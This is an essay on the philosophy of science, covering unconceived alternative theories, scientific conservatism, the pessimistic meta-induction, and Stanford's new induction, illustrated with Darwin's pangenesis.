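Weak memory may both shorten a person's list of hypotheses and keep them from noticing how short it is. Gettys and colleagues call such a person a "fat and happy" hypothesis generator, meaning someone who is content with the list but should be worried about it.

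People may miss theories partly because of how they search their memories. When participants had several pieces of evidence, they seemed to use two or three of them to call up a hypothesis and then check it against the rest. Checking took about 0.7 seconds for each extra piece of evidence, compared with 1.8 seconds when people had to produce the hypothesis themselves. This procedure removes bad hypotheses efficiently, but a hypothesis that would pass every check may never come up if no two or three pieces of evidence bring it to mind.

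Mehle's *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task* gave descriptions of faulty cars to professional mechanics and to students who knew something about cars. The mechanics thought of about as many possible causes as the students, averaging 3.36 per problem to the students' 3.43, while the pooled lists of all the participants contained 17.8. Each participant also estimated the probability that their own list included the true cause. These estimates were too high overall, because if they had all been right, the probabilities of the causes in the pooled list would have added up to about 5, and they cannot add up to more than 1.

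Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had also tried their car problem on mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and concluded that they were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics gave "all other problems" 21.5% when it should have had 44.1%, which is about half the correct figure, while the students gave less than a third of theirs. There were only 29 mechanics, but the later experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* fit this reading. People who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, though they still failed to adjust fully for the missing branches.

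It is unclear how much of this applies to science. Scientists have years to think about a problem and colleagues who want to prove them wrong, while these participants had one session. But the participants' task was also much easier in one way, because they could have recognised every answer they missed. Nobody in Newton's time could have recalled general relativity, which did not yet exist. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how often scientists miss theories. They are better evidence that people can't tell for themselves how much they have missed, and there is little reason to expect them to do better when nobody has invented the missing theory.

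### Chamberlin's remedy

The first explanation someone hears can also affect which others they think of. Gettys and colleagues described an unknown place where people spend little time, which has unusual smells and opens only during business hours. Participants first told that it might be a bakery tended to suggest restaurants and flower shops. Those first told that it might be a dump thought of chemical plants and public toilets. Unusual smells fit both groups of places, but people seemed to remember the smells as pleasant or unpleasant, and then searched for places that matched that interpretation instead of the evidence.

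The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin had described a similar danger in 1890, in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*. An investigator who thinks of an original explanation, Chamberlin wrote, soon feels a "parental affection" for it, looks for facts that support it and stretches it to cover those that do not. Resolving to treat it as a mere working hypothesis helps only a little, because a single hypothesis easily becomes a favourite. Chamberlin's remedy was to develop in parallel every reasonable explanation one can think of, which keeps the investigator from favouring any one of them.

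Chamberlin thought the method also discouraged people from stopping at one cause when several had been at work. A geologist explaining the basins of the Great Lakes, for example, might have to work out how much was due to river erosion before the ice age, how much to scraping by glaciers, and how much to the bending of the Earth's crust under their weight. Someone who asked only which of these hypotheses was right would miss the best answer, which combines them.

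Later experiments give this advice some support. Participants who had heard about the bakery or the dump lost most of their bias if they first thought of one place that fitted the evidence for a different reason. In *Early Diagnostic Suggestions Improve Accuracy of GPs* (2015), Kostopoulou and colleagues tested a related idea by having 297 British family doctors each diagnose nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking the patient any questions, another saw suggestions only after settling on a diagnosis, and a control group had no help. The early list raised accuracy by about six percentage points over the control group. The late suggestions made no clear difference, perhaps because the doctors were already attached to their own answers.

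But someone first had to think of the items on the doctors' list. Chamberlin's method protects people from neglecting explanations they can readily think of, and it may prompt them to think of some less obvious ones. It can't supply an explanation that nobody is able to think of.

### Whether communities search better than individuals

No single scientist has to supply all the theories in a field, so individual failings might not matter much. Stanford argued that today's scientists are unlikely to be better than their predecessors at thinking of all the well-supported alternatives. In 2008 Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied that today's scientific communities may be better at it even if their members are not. Godfrey-Smith thought that eliminative inference depends unusually heavily on the community, which must be reasonably large and offer the right incentives. Scientific communities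 are now far larger than in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and information spreads through them much more easily.

Gettys and colleagues compared individuals with small groups on guessing a student's major. The value of q was 0.335 for people working alone, 0.427 for groups of four who discussed the problem, and 0.540 when the experimenters pooled the lists of four people who had worked separately. Adding the knowledge of three more people therefore raised q by about 20 percentage points, but discussion reduced that gain by about 11 points. Four people in discussion did only as well as the pooled lists of 1.8 people. Godfrey-Smith and Stanford disagree about the size of the same two effects in science, where a larger community brings more ideas but its members also influence what the others are willing to pursue.

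In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) argues that scientists now miss more theories than they used to. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most European and American scientists were amateurs who lived on private wealth, patronage or another job. A patron might interfere with their work, but few patrons knew enough to insist on a particular theory, and different patrons wanted different things. Professional scientists' livelihoods depend on what their colleagues think of their research, so they all have a reason to avoid ideas those colleagues consider hopeless.

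After the Second World War, governments began to fund most academic research through grants for specific projects, with panels of other scientists reviewing the proposals. A professional scientist in 1900 had to impress colleagues with results but could choose how to get them, whereas a scientist applying for a grant has to persuade a panel before starting. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Luis Alvarez said that no group of peers would have approved building his 72-inch bubble chamber. In a survey of applicants to the US National Science Foundation, two-thirds agreed that the agency was unlikely to fund risky exploratory research because such proposals rarely get good reviews.

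Stanford's last change is the growth of "Big Science", in which large teams share expensive equipment under a few senior leaders. Thomas Kuhn had argued that newcomers to a field are the most likely source of radically new theories, but young scientists now spend many years working on someone else's programme. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the median age at which researchers with PhDs first led their own project rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 won more than half of NIH's competitive awards in 1980 and less than 17% in 2003. Leaders who want to take risks also have to consider the students and junior colleagues whose careers depend on the next grant.

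Stanford concludes that today's scientific communities test and apply theories better than earlier ones did, but are worse at thinking of fundamentally new ones. His account of the incentives is convincing, and Godfrey-Smith had already said that a larger community helps only if its incentives are right. His comparison with the past is weaker. Gentlemen amateurs were free to pursue odd ideas, but they were very few and came from a narrow part of society. The NIH figures show that young researchers have lost independence, but not what theories they would have proposed with more of it. Stanford admits it is hard to weigh the changes he describes against the growth and increasing diversity of science. He relies partly on complaints about conservatism from scientists and, more tellingly, from the people who run the funding agencies. An acting NIH director said its system was good at ruling out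 bad research but probably discouraged "really transformative research".

### Reviewers and networks

Experiments on reviewers give more direct evidence of conservatism. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent 75 referees for a psychology journal versions of a manuscript that described the same procedure but reported different results. Referees were more likely to recommend publication, and gave the same methods higher marks, when the results agreed with their presumed theoretical views.

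Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) invented an obesity trial and wrote it up in two versions, one about a conventional treatment and the other about an unorthodox one. They sent each of 398 reviewers one version and received 141 usable replies. The odds of a favourable rating for importance were about three times as high for the conventional version, but the margin of error was wide, and there could have been almost no difference. Resch and colleagues thought the bias was probably too small to keep good unorthodox papers out of print.

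Some of this bias is reasonable. By Bayes' rule, a treatment that was initially less likely to work than a conventional one remains less likely to work after equally good results, and Resch and colleagues had deliberately chosen an implausible treatment. This defense is weaker for Mahoney's referees, who gave the methods themselves lower ratings. Both experiments also concern finished papers, so they can show that reviewers hinder unorthodox ideas, but not how many scientists give up on such ideas before writing anything.

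Even the free flow of information, which Godfrey-Smith counted as an advantage, may have a drawback. Kevin Zollman (2007, 2010) used a mathematical model in which scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each uses the method that looks more promising and learns from the results of those they are in contact with. If everyone sees everyone else's results, the community agrees sooner but is also more likely to agree on the worse method. A run of unlucky results can persuade everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. When the scientists have fewer contacts, some keep using the better method for longer.

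*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this effect is mostly confined to hard cases, where the community is small and the two methods are nearly equal. The scientists in Zollman's model also know about both methods from the start, so the model can explain how a community drops a good theory too soon, but not why nobody thinks of one.

Reforming the grant system would not remove every source of conservatism. In *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research*, Bedessem (2019) argues that some of it comes from research itself, because scientists find it hard to set aside the concepts they work with and any research practice tends to narrow to its own local goals. Bedessem's example is Oswald Avery's discovery of the chemical nature of genes. If Bedessem is right, the amateurs whom Stanford admires must have had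 much of this conservatism too.

### Measuring how science changes

Stanford was writing before the largest attempts to measure conservatism from publication records. The best known is by Park, Leahey and Funk, who analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023). Their measure, the CD index, depends on what later authors cite. If they cite a paper without citing the earlier work it was based on, the paper seems to have replaced that work. If they cite both, it seems to have built on it. The index is

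CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later works that cite only the paper, b the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and c the number that cite only its sources. It runs from −1 to 1. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field.

Holst and colleagues (2024) argue that most of the decline comes from faulty records. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, it can't show later papers citing that paper's sources, so b and c are zero and any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are more common in older records, which would make old papers look disruptive. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers without references, the decline largely disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk reply that a significant decline remains after removing these papers, and that their critics used a dataset with many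 more of the faulty records. Other critics point out that reference lists have grown longer, which makes later authors more likely to cite a paper's sources along with the paper.

The original figure probably overstates the decline, though by how much is still in dispute. Even an agreed figure would not settle the argument about unconceived alternatives, because scientists would publish fewer disruptive papers if their communities had become too conservative, but also if their main theories were right and there was less left to overturn.

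In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin got around part of this difficulty by studying the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. A death changes who dominates a field without changing how much there is to discover. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, relative to similar fields whose leading scientists had survived. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

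So some good ideas were not reaching these fields while the leading scientist was alive. Few of those scientists had held posts on journals or funding panels that would have let them keep rivals out, so outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge them. This is some of the best evidence for Stanford's side, although a new line of work in a subfield of biology is usually much less than a rival theory. It also suggests that a field can recover from this kind of narrowness fairly quickly.

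Scientists' tools may also affect the range of their work. Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the papers that used AI collectively covered a range of topics about 4.6% smaller than that of the papers that did not, and scientists working on the same topics engaged less with one another's work. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards problems that already have plenty of data.

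The contraction is small, and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the tools from the choices of the people who adopted them. A narrower range of topics also doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range of theories, since scientists can study many topics with one theory or propose several theories about one topic. And most of these papers used AI to analyse data rather than to propose hypotheses.

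### The case for some conservatism

In *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, Dellsén uses *theoretical conservatism* to mean the tendency to work within an existing framework instead of looking for radically different ones. Some conservatism is useful, because scientists who abandoned a theory at the first sign of trouble would seldom learn what it could explain. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, for example, astronomers kept Newton's theory and found Neptune.

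Conservatism also saves money, since funding more research that experts consider misguided will, as Stanford concedes, mean funding more that achieves nothing. He would keep peer review but spend a larger share of public money in other ways, such as on prizes or on grants to outstanding people instead of particular projects. This seems sensible even if one doubts that earlier communities were better at finding new theories, because researchers funded in different ways will probably miss different theories.

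How much to spend searching for radically different theories may depend on how far one trusts present ones. Stanford argues that scientific realists can be relaxed about conservatism in research, because if the central parts of our best theories are approximately true, such a search will probably fail. Opponents of realism expect that there are better theories still to be found, so they have more reason to fund the search.

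Dellsén agrees that realists should think a search for new theories less likely to succeed, but replies that the value of the search also depends on how valuable each result would be. A realist expects a successful new theory to be approximately true in important respects, while an anti-realist expects scientists to eventually replace it too. If realists think success half as likely as anti-realists do, but three times as valuable, they can expect to gain more from searching. Dellsén argues that realists also gain more from a failed search, because it gives them greater confirmation of the theory they already hold.

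Dellsén uses dark matter as an example. According to the standard model of cosmology, this invisible material makes up about 27% of the universe's mass and energy. Most astrophysicists work within that model, but a few are developing Modified Newtonian Dynamics, which changes the laws of motion and gravity to avoid the need for dark matter. According to Dellsén's argument, someone who is fairly sure dark matter exists can still have good reason to support the rival research.

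The argument is persuasive about failed searches, provided that people searched hard enough to have had some chance of finding a rival, but it is less persuasive about successful ones. If a rival to dark matter turned out to be clearly better, realists would have been wrong about one of the best-supported ideas in cosmology, and it isn't clear that they should stay as confident that the next theory is approximately true.

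## The record of abandoned theories: the pessimistic meta-induction

Dellsén's anti-realist expects scientists to replace even a good new theory eventually. The usual reason is that scientists have already replaced so many. They explained and predicted a great deal with theories they now reject, so the success of today's theories may not guarantee that they are true. Philosophers call this argument the *pessimistic meta-induction*.

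The argument was popular before philosophers took it up. *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Stathis Psillos's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces it to a quarrel in Paris in the 1890s over the supposed "bankruptcy of science". Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that later generations would regard some of the science of his time much as his contemporaries regarded medieval scholasticism. He thought people had no right to assume that their own century was an exception. The physiologist Charles Richet answered with an induction in the other direction. In 1823 two researchers had declared it almost certain that nobody would isolate the colouring matter of blood, and forty years later chemists had isolated haemoglobin.

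Henri Poincaré described the argument in 1900, when he told a congress of physicists that people see "ruins accumulated on ruins" and conclude that the theories in fashion will soon fall too. He rejected this conclusion because he thought that something of each theory survives. Hilary Putnam, who called the argument a "meta-induction" in 1978, did not endorse it either. He reasoned that if no term in the science of fifty years ago referred to anything real, we should expect the same of the terms scientists use now. Realists had to find a way to avoid this disastrous conclusion.

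### Laudan's list

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) used the record of past theories to attack realism directly. His target was the *no-miracles argument*, in which realists infer that successful theories are true because their success would otherwise seem a miracle. Laudan counted a theory as successful if it explained a broad range of facts and made predictions that came true. He listed a dozen successful theories whose central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, refer to nothing. They include the theories of crystalline spheres in ancient astronomy, humours in early medicine and vital forces in physiology.

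Phlogiston theory is one of the best-known examples. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that anything that burns contains phlogiston and releases it in burning. They could explain why a candle goes out in a sealed jar (the air can absorb only so much phlogiston) and why heating a metal's powdery calx with charcoal restores the metal (it regains phlogiston from the charcoal). They also recognised that burning, rusting and breathing are related, as chemists still do. But phlogiston does not exist, and a burning substance takes up oxygen instead.

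Caloric was a weightless fluid that supposedly made bodies hot. Lavoisier, Laplace and others used it to explain how heat spreads and what it does in chemical reactions. Laplace also used it to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was well below the measured one. A sound wave compresses the air too quickly for the resulting heat to escape, which makes the air springier and the wave faster. Laplace's correction was right even though heat is the motion of molecules and not a fluid.

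The ether is probably Laudan's strongest case. Fresnel's wave theory, which relied on it, implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc. Hardly anyone expected this, but an experiment confirmed it.

Realists might say that these theories were approximately true. Laudan replied that a theory can't be close to the truth if the things it is mainly about don't exist. Many realists now answer that only some parts of such theories were responsible for their success, and that those parts survived. Laudan also guessed, without offering a count, that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms refer, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose central terms do not.

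Some realists restrict their claims to *mature* sciences, which excludes the theory of humours. But they often define a mature science as one in which new theories preserve older ones as special cases, and on that definition no mature science could supply a counterexample. The restriction also fails to exclude the ether, which belonged to nineteenth-century mathematical physics. Putnam himself said that physics is a mature science if any science is.

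### What the list could prove

On the simplest reading, the argument is that most successful past theories were false, so most successful present ones probably are too. This is odd because we reject the phlogiston theory on the basis of modern chemistry. If modern chemistry is probably false as well, we lose our reason for rejecting phlogiston.

Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, avoids the difficulty by treating Laudan's argument as a *reductio*, which assumes the opponent's view and derives a contradiction from it. Suppose that success is a reliable test of truth. Then most of today's successful theories are true. Past theories differ from them in important ways, so most past theories are false. But many of those false theories were successful too, so success is not a reliable test. The assumption that today's theories are true comes from the realist, so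 the pessimist doesn't have to believe it. The conclusion is also weaker, namely that success gives us no good reason to believe today's theories, which could be so even if all of them were true.

In *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, Ruhmkorff objects that pessimists rely on induction, one of the scientific methods whose results they want to discredit. This objection seems less serious, because a pessimist can trust inductions from observed cases and doubt only the inference from a theory's success to its truth about unobservable things.

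Timothy Lyons treats the list as a set of counterexamples. He argues that realism rules out successful theories that could not be approximately true, and that some such theories exist. On this reading a single case is enough to refute realism, but realists can easily accept a single case, because few of them think that success guarantees truth. Psillos compares the connection between success and truth to the one between being a bird and flying, which kiwis do not disprove. To show that success is an unreliable sign of truth, pessimists need to know how often successful theories fail to be approximately true.

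### How common true theories are

Lewis, in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy* (2001), argued that success could be a good test of truth even if most successful theories of the past were false. The proportion of successful theories that are false depends partly on the *base rate*, which is the share of all theories that are true. Similarly, when a disease is rare, even a good test can produce more false alarms than correct diagnoses.

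Suppose that 5% of past theories were true and that 60% of today's are. Suppose also that at both times 95% of true theories and 10% of false ones are successful. For every 1,000 theories, we would then expect:

| | Past | Today |
|---|---|---|
| True and successful | 47.5 | 570 |
| False and successful | 95 | 40 |
| Share of successful theories that are true | 33% | 93% |

Two-thirds of the successful past theories are false, yet the test is equally good in both columns. (With the same test, Laudan's ratio of six to one would mean that fewer than 2% of past theories were true.)

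The columns differ only because the example assumes that the base rate rose from 5% to 60%. If it were still 5%, two-thirds of today's successful theories would be false. But realists don't need a base rate near 60%, because with this test a successful theory is more likely true than not once the base rate exceeds about 9.5%.

It is also an assumption that success is a good test of truth. Two-thirds of the successful past theories would also be false if 20% of all past theories had been true and nearly half of the false ones had succeeded, and Laudan's complaint about the test would then be right. Laudan also gave reasons to doubt that true theories nearly always succeed. Wegener's theory of moving continents did badly for about thirty years, and atomic theories did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned them.

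We could in principle detect a rise in the base rate by counting. In the example, about 14% of past theories succeed, compared with 61% of today's. Lewis accepts that a realist who argues this way must hold that successful theories were once rare and are now common. Saatsi thinks a glance through the *Journal of Mathematical Physics* is enough to make this incredible. He also asks which failures we should count, since we might include every idea in a journal or only the proposals of eminent scientists. Saatsi seems right that nobody could collect these numbers in a principled way. But without them, Laudan's list doesn't show how often false theories succeed, so it can't establish that success is a poor test in Lewis's sense.

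Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, argue that both sides commit the base rate fallacy. The no-miracles argument does so because, if true theories are rare enough, passing a test is poor evidence of truth, even when few false theories pass it. They think this explains why neither side can win with *wholesale* arguments about science in general, and why *retail* arguments about particular cases may be more useful. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the charge wrongly assumes a random draw from a population of theories. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, defends the charge against Psillos, but considers whether realists would do better to treat the no-miracles argument as an inference to the best explanation. They would then face the problem of the bad lot again.

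### Many changes in a few places

Marc Lange raised a different objection in 2002. In his example, you join a company's ten-member board and learn that its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. You might expect to lose your seat soon, but nine of the members may have been there all along, with only the tenth seat changing. You therefore can't judge how secure any particular member is from the total number of changes.

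Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, gives figures that help apply this to science. If 100 fields have one accepted theory each, and there have been 300 replacements, then scientists have refuted three-quarters of the 400 theories they ever accepted. There might have been three replacements in every field, or thirty in each of ten fields and none in the other ninety. In the second case, judging by what scientists believe now, their predecessors were right about at least ninety of their hundred theories at every moment in the past.

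Lange concluded that pessimists need to show that, at most times in the past, most of the theories scientists accepted were false. This is harder than compiling a long list of abandoned theories. Saatsi answers that Laudan's reductio concerns whether success is a sign of truth. It doesn't predict that theories will be replaced, and a false theory might stay in place forever.

That is a fair defence of Laudan, but anyone deciding how far to trust a particular theory will still want to know whether its field has been stable. Saatsi doubts that stability helps unless realists can show that truth best explains why a theory has been accepted and successful for so long. Newton's theory of gravity is a difficult case for them, since it was accepted for more than two centuries before general relativity replaced it.

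### Drawing a random sample

Laudan picked his examples because they were successful and false, so they can't show how common such theories are. Lyons and Peter Vickers have since compiled lists with more impressive successes, such as Paul Dirac's prediction of the positron. Mizrahi objects in *Historical Inductions* that advocates of these newer arguments also picked cases that suited them.

In 2013 Mizrahi drew a random sample of 40 theories. He searched Oxford's dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics and *The Oxford Companion to the History of Modern Science* for the word "theory", found 124 instances and used a random number generator to choose the 40. He classed 29 as accepted, 6 as abandoned and 5 as debated. Even if the debated theories are counted as false, only about 27% had failed.

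A blog post, *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), points out that three of the four books are guides to present-day science, which are much less likely than histories to include discarded theories. Ruhmkorff makes the same objection. The blogger adds that there has been less time to find evidence against recent theories, and that something that happens 15% or 27% of the time hardly seems like a miracle.

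In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi reports a second sample, drawn from 1,046 entries in the chemistry and physics dictionaries and the *Companion*. This time he searched for "entity" and "posit" as well as "theory". Of 40 items, he classed 32 as accepted, 5 as debated and 3 as abandoned, namely the ether, absolute space and an old theory of how embryos develop. He notes that the dictionaries have entries on caloric and phlogiston. But the dictionaries may still under-represent abandoned theories. The sample also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as one theory. Five of the 32 accepted items are ions, ion pairs, radical ions, counterions and ion atmospheres, and all five would have to be abandoned together if there were no ions.

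A more basic problem is that someone sampling the reference books of 1850 would probably also have found that scientists accepted most of the theories in them, including the ether theory. To find out how many accepted theories last, one could sample what textbooks taught as established in, say, 1800, 1850 and 1900, and check how much of it scientists still accept. This would also test the premise that Lange said pessimists need. Ruhmkorff suggests asking historians which theories the scientists in a field accepted, how widely and for how long. Researchers could then analyse the answers with the methods used to study patients' survival, which would let them include theories that are still accepted without assuming that these are true.

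Mizrahi's figures would not be entirely reassuring even if they were accurate. Fahrbach distinguishes the claim that most successful theories of the past were refuted from the weaker claim that a significant fraction were, say 20%. He thinks even the weaker claim would refute realism, because some of today's theories would then be false and we would not know which. That conclusion seems too strong, because if one successful theory in five is false and we can't tell which, each still has an 80% chance of being true, and realists claim only that our successful theories are *probably* approximately true. But most people are much more than 80% confident in the germ theory of disease.

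### The growth of science

Fahrbach's main objection is that the pessimists' examples are too old. Over the last 300 years, the number of scientific articles published annually has doubled every 15 to 22 years. If growth is steady, the share of all articles that appeared during the last *n* doublings is

1 − 1/2ⁿ

With the number of articles doubling every 20 years, three-quarters of all articles published by 2010 appeared after 1970. Using articles as a rough measure of work, Fahrbach calculates that scientists have done at least 95% of their work since 1915 and at least 80% since 1950. By his reckoning, they abandoned every theory on Laudan's list during the first 5% of that work.

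On this view, a theory's stability should be measured by how much scientific work it has survived rather than how many years. Fahrbach finds that the best theories have been entirely stable for the last 50 to 80 years, despite all the new research. His examples include the theory of evolution, the existence of billions of galaxies, and the claims that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases and that the brain is a network of neurons. He doubts that pessimists can name more than one or two equally successful theories that scientists have abandoned in that time.

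Wray replied in 2013 that earlier generations could have said the same. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, someone in 1950 could have dismissed the failures before 1890 as unrepresentative, and someone in 1890 could have dismissed those before 1830. Fahrbach's own formula supports Wray. If the number of articles doubles every 20 years, the last 80 years will always contain about 94% of all the articles published so far. A physicist in 1890 could have added that Newton's mechanics and the wave theory of light had been stable for decades, yet relativity and quantum mechanics replaced them within forty years.

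Fahrbach might answer that the total amount of evidence matters, not the share that is recent. Scientists had published about 2 million articles by 1900 and between 60 and 80 million by 2010. Psillos similarly objects that Wray treats science as equally far from the truth at every date, as if general relativity were no safer than Aristotle's crystalline spheres. General relativity surely is safer, but we can't work out how much safer from the number of articles. Florian Müller expects each new piece of work to yield less progress than the last, because basic results usually come faster than advanced ones. Fahrbach himself says that the connection between the amount of work and the success of theories still needs to be established.

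Laudan's article also mentions a more recent example that isn't on his list. Until the 1960s, most geologists worked successfully with theories in which the continents don't move sideways. With scientific work doubling every 20 years, scientists had by 1965 done about a fifth of all the work they would do by 2010, so this change doesn't belong to the distant past. Several of Fahrbach's stable theories are also quite unlike the theory of the ether. People can see neurons through a microscope, for example, and it would be surprising if we turned out not to have any. His evidence is less reassuring about what matter or space is fundamentally like.

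### One field at a time

In *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, Roush (2010) argues that pessimists must show that our predecessors' unreliability is relevant to our own. It is most clearly relevant when their questions and methods were similar to ours. This is a good reason to prefer what Ruhmkorff calls *local* inductions, confined to one field or method, to *global* ones about all of science.

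Ruhmkorff takes an example from medicine, John Ioannidis's review of 45 highly cited studies that had found a treatment effective. Later, more powerful studies contradicted 16% of them and found that another 16% had exaggerated the effect at least twofold. Nobody had retested 24%, so 41% of the retested findings had been contradicted or found to be exaggerated. For example, a 1991 study seemed to show that hormone therapy greatly reduces women's risk of coronary disease, but studies in 1998 and 2002 found that it makes coronary outcomes worse. Someone who reads a new study of this kind should expect a similar risk of error.

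This induction avoids several problems with Laudan's. Studies are easier to count than theories, and these came from a short period in which methods changed little. Ioannidis also found signs that a result might not hold up. The studies that failed had a median of 624 participants, compared with 2,165 for those that held up, and five of the six non-randomized studies failed. But these findings concern first reports that a treatment works, and they give no reason to doubt the germ theory of disease.

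A local induction about fundamental theories rests on far fewer cases. An induction about the present theory of light, for example, has only a small sample of earlier theories, which described light as projectiles, waves in an ether or waves in an electromagnetic field. Pessimists can add cases from chemistry and medicine, but these are less relevant.

Within one field, past failures may even favour the present theory, because competing theories exclude one another and refuting some leaves more probability for the others. Ruhmkorff calls this *attrition* and illustrates it with Hercule Poirot. When five suspects turn out to have alibis, Poirot becomes more suspicious of the remaining ones rather than inferring that nobody committed the murder.

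Attrition helps the present theory only if the true theory may still be among the candidates. Ruhmkorff illustrates this with an urn that starts with one red ball, for the true theory, and 99 white ones, for false theories. There is a 10% chance that the red ball has leaked out, meaning that the true theory is not among those available. The probability of a leak rises with each white ball drawn, to 18% after 50, 53% after 90 and 92% after 99. The chance that the next ball is red also rises, but only from 0.9% at the start to about 8% for the last ball. If the initial chance of a leak were one in a thousand, however, the last ball would have a 91% chance of being red.

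The same run of failures can therefore support pessimism or optimism, depending on how likely it was at the start that the true theory was missing. Real science is harder to model, since scientists don't begin with a full urn and many later theories hadn't been thought of earlier. Ruhmkorff concludes that pessimists must give evidence that enough plausible theories remain unconceived. A list of abandoned theories doesn't provide that evidence, so Stanford looked for it in the theories that past scientists had failed to think of.

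## The record of missed alternatives: Stanford's new induction

In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford (2006) argues that past scientists repeatedly accepted theories that later failed, when their evidence supported equally well an alternative that nobody had thought of. Later scientists accepted these alternatives, so they were not evil-demon hypotheses or trivial rewordings of the earlier theories.

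Stanford calls the resulting argument the *new induction*. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, sets it out in three steps, roughly as follows:

1. Past scientists typically failed to think of serious alternatives to the successful theories they favoured.
2. So present scientists probably fail to think of serious alternatives to theirs.
3. So we should not believe our best theories where they depend on eliminative inference.

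Stanford supports the first step with a list of fields in which one theory has followed another. Doctors blamed disease on unbalanced humours, then on bad air, then on contagion and finally on germs. Chemists went from phlogiston to Lavoisier's oxygen theory and then to Dalton's atoms. Laudan used some of the same examples, but Stanford is concerned with the alternatives that scientists missed rather than the falsity of the theories they accepted. The chemists who accepted the phlogiston theory had not thought of another theory that their evidence would have supported equally well.

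### Counting theorists instead of theories

Realists often answer the pessimistic meta-induction by saying that today's theories are better than abandoned ones. Stanford can agree, because his new induction concerns scientists' ability to think of all the theories their evidence supports, and inheriting a better theory doesn't improve that ability. Lipton compared the history of science to natural selection, in which failed theories die out and leave fitter ones behind. Magnus replies that natural selection can only favour variants that have arisen, and scientists can only select theories that somebody has imagined. To block the new induction, a realist has to argue that today's theorists search for alternatives better than their predecessors did, perhaps because they belong to larger communities. Stanford disputes that they do.

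Magnus also thinks that scientists are easier to count than theories. Nobody could list all the theories that physicists considered between 1800 and 1850, but there was a definite number of physicists. This advantage seems smaller than it sounds, because five hundred chemists who learned the phlogiston theory from the same textbooks and all missed the oxygen theory would hardly provide five hundred independent failures. The sample is effectively a modest number of episodes and fields.

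Stanford's conclusion is narrower than that of the older argument, because it applies only to beliefs that rest on eliminative inference, and only where scientists have no good reason to think their list of alternatives is complete. Newton had a good reason when he asked about the direction of the force on a planet, but Stanford thinks scientists rarely have one when they theorise about the constitution of matter, the remote past or the structure of the universe. He accepts that microscopic creatures exist and that prehistoric ones existed, but thinks his argument undermines the claims that rocks consist of atoms and that humans share an ancestor with spiders.

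Magnus objects that Stanford has not shown that all the claims he targets depend on eliminating alternatives. These include the claim that gravity bends the light of distant stars. Observations during eclipses show that the Sun bends passing light, and concluding that other stars do too is an ordinary generalisation from a typical case. Magnus seems right that each claim has to be checked separately, which makes the new induction much less sweeping than Stanford sometimes suggests.

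### Heredity from Darwin to Weismann

Stanford's most detailed case is nineteenth-century research on heredity. Charles Darwin published his theory, *pangenesis*, in 1868, although Hodge (2010), in *The Darwin of pangenesis*, thinks Darwin first worked it out in about 1841 or 1842 and changed it little afterwards. Darwin proposed that every part of the body throws off tiny invisible particles called *gemmules*, which travel through the body, multiply by dividing and collect in the reproductive organs. Gemmules from both parents then combine to form the offspring.

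Darwin could explain a wide range of facts this way. On his account, children resemble their parents because they grow from gemmules that came from every part of their parents' bodies. Some animals can regrow a lost limb because gemmules gather at the wound. A child can resemble a grandparent more than a parent because gemmules can lie dormant for generations. Like many naturalists of the time, Darwin also believed that animals can pass on changes they acquire during life, and a changed part of the body would presumably send out changed gemmules.

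Suppose a father and daughter have the same nose. According to pangenesis, the father's nose produced gemmules that helped to build the daughter's. In a *common-cause* theory, such as modern genetics, both noses develop from hereditary material that was already in the egg from which the father grew, and which he passed on to her. His nose contributes nothing to hers. Stanford argues that Darwin did not conceive of this possibility, and failed to grasp it even when his cousin Francis Galton presented a version of it. In print Darwin called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis", but he told a friend that if it failed now, it would one day reappear under another name.

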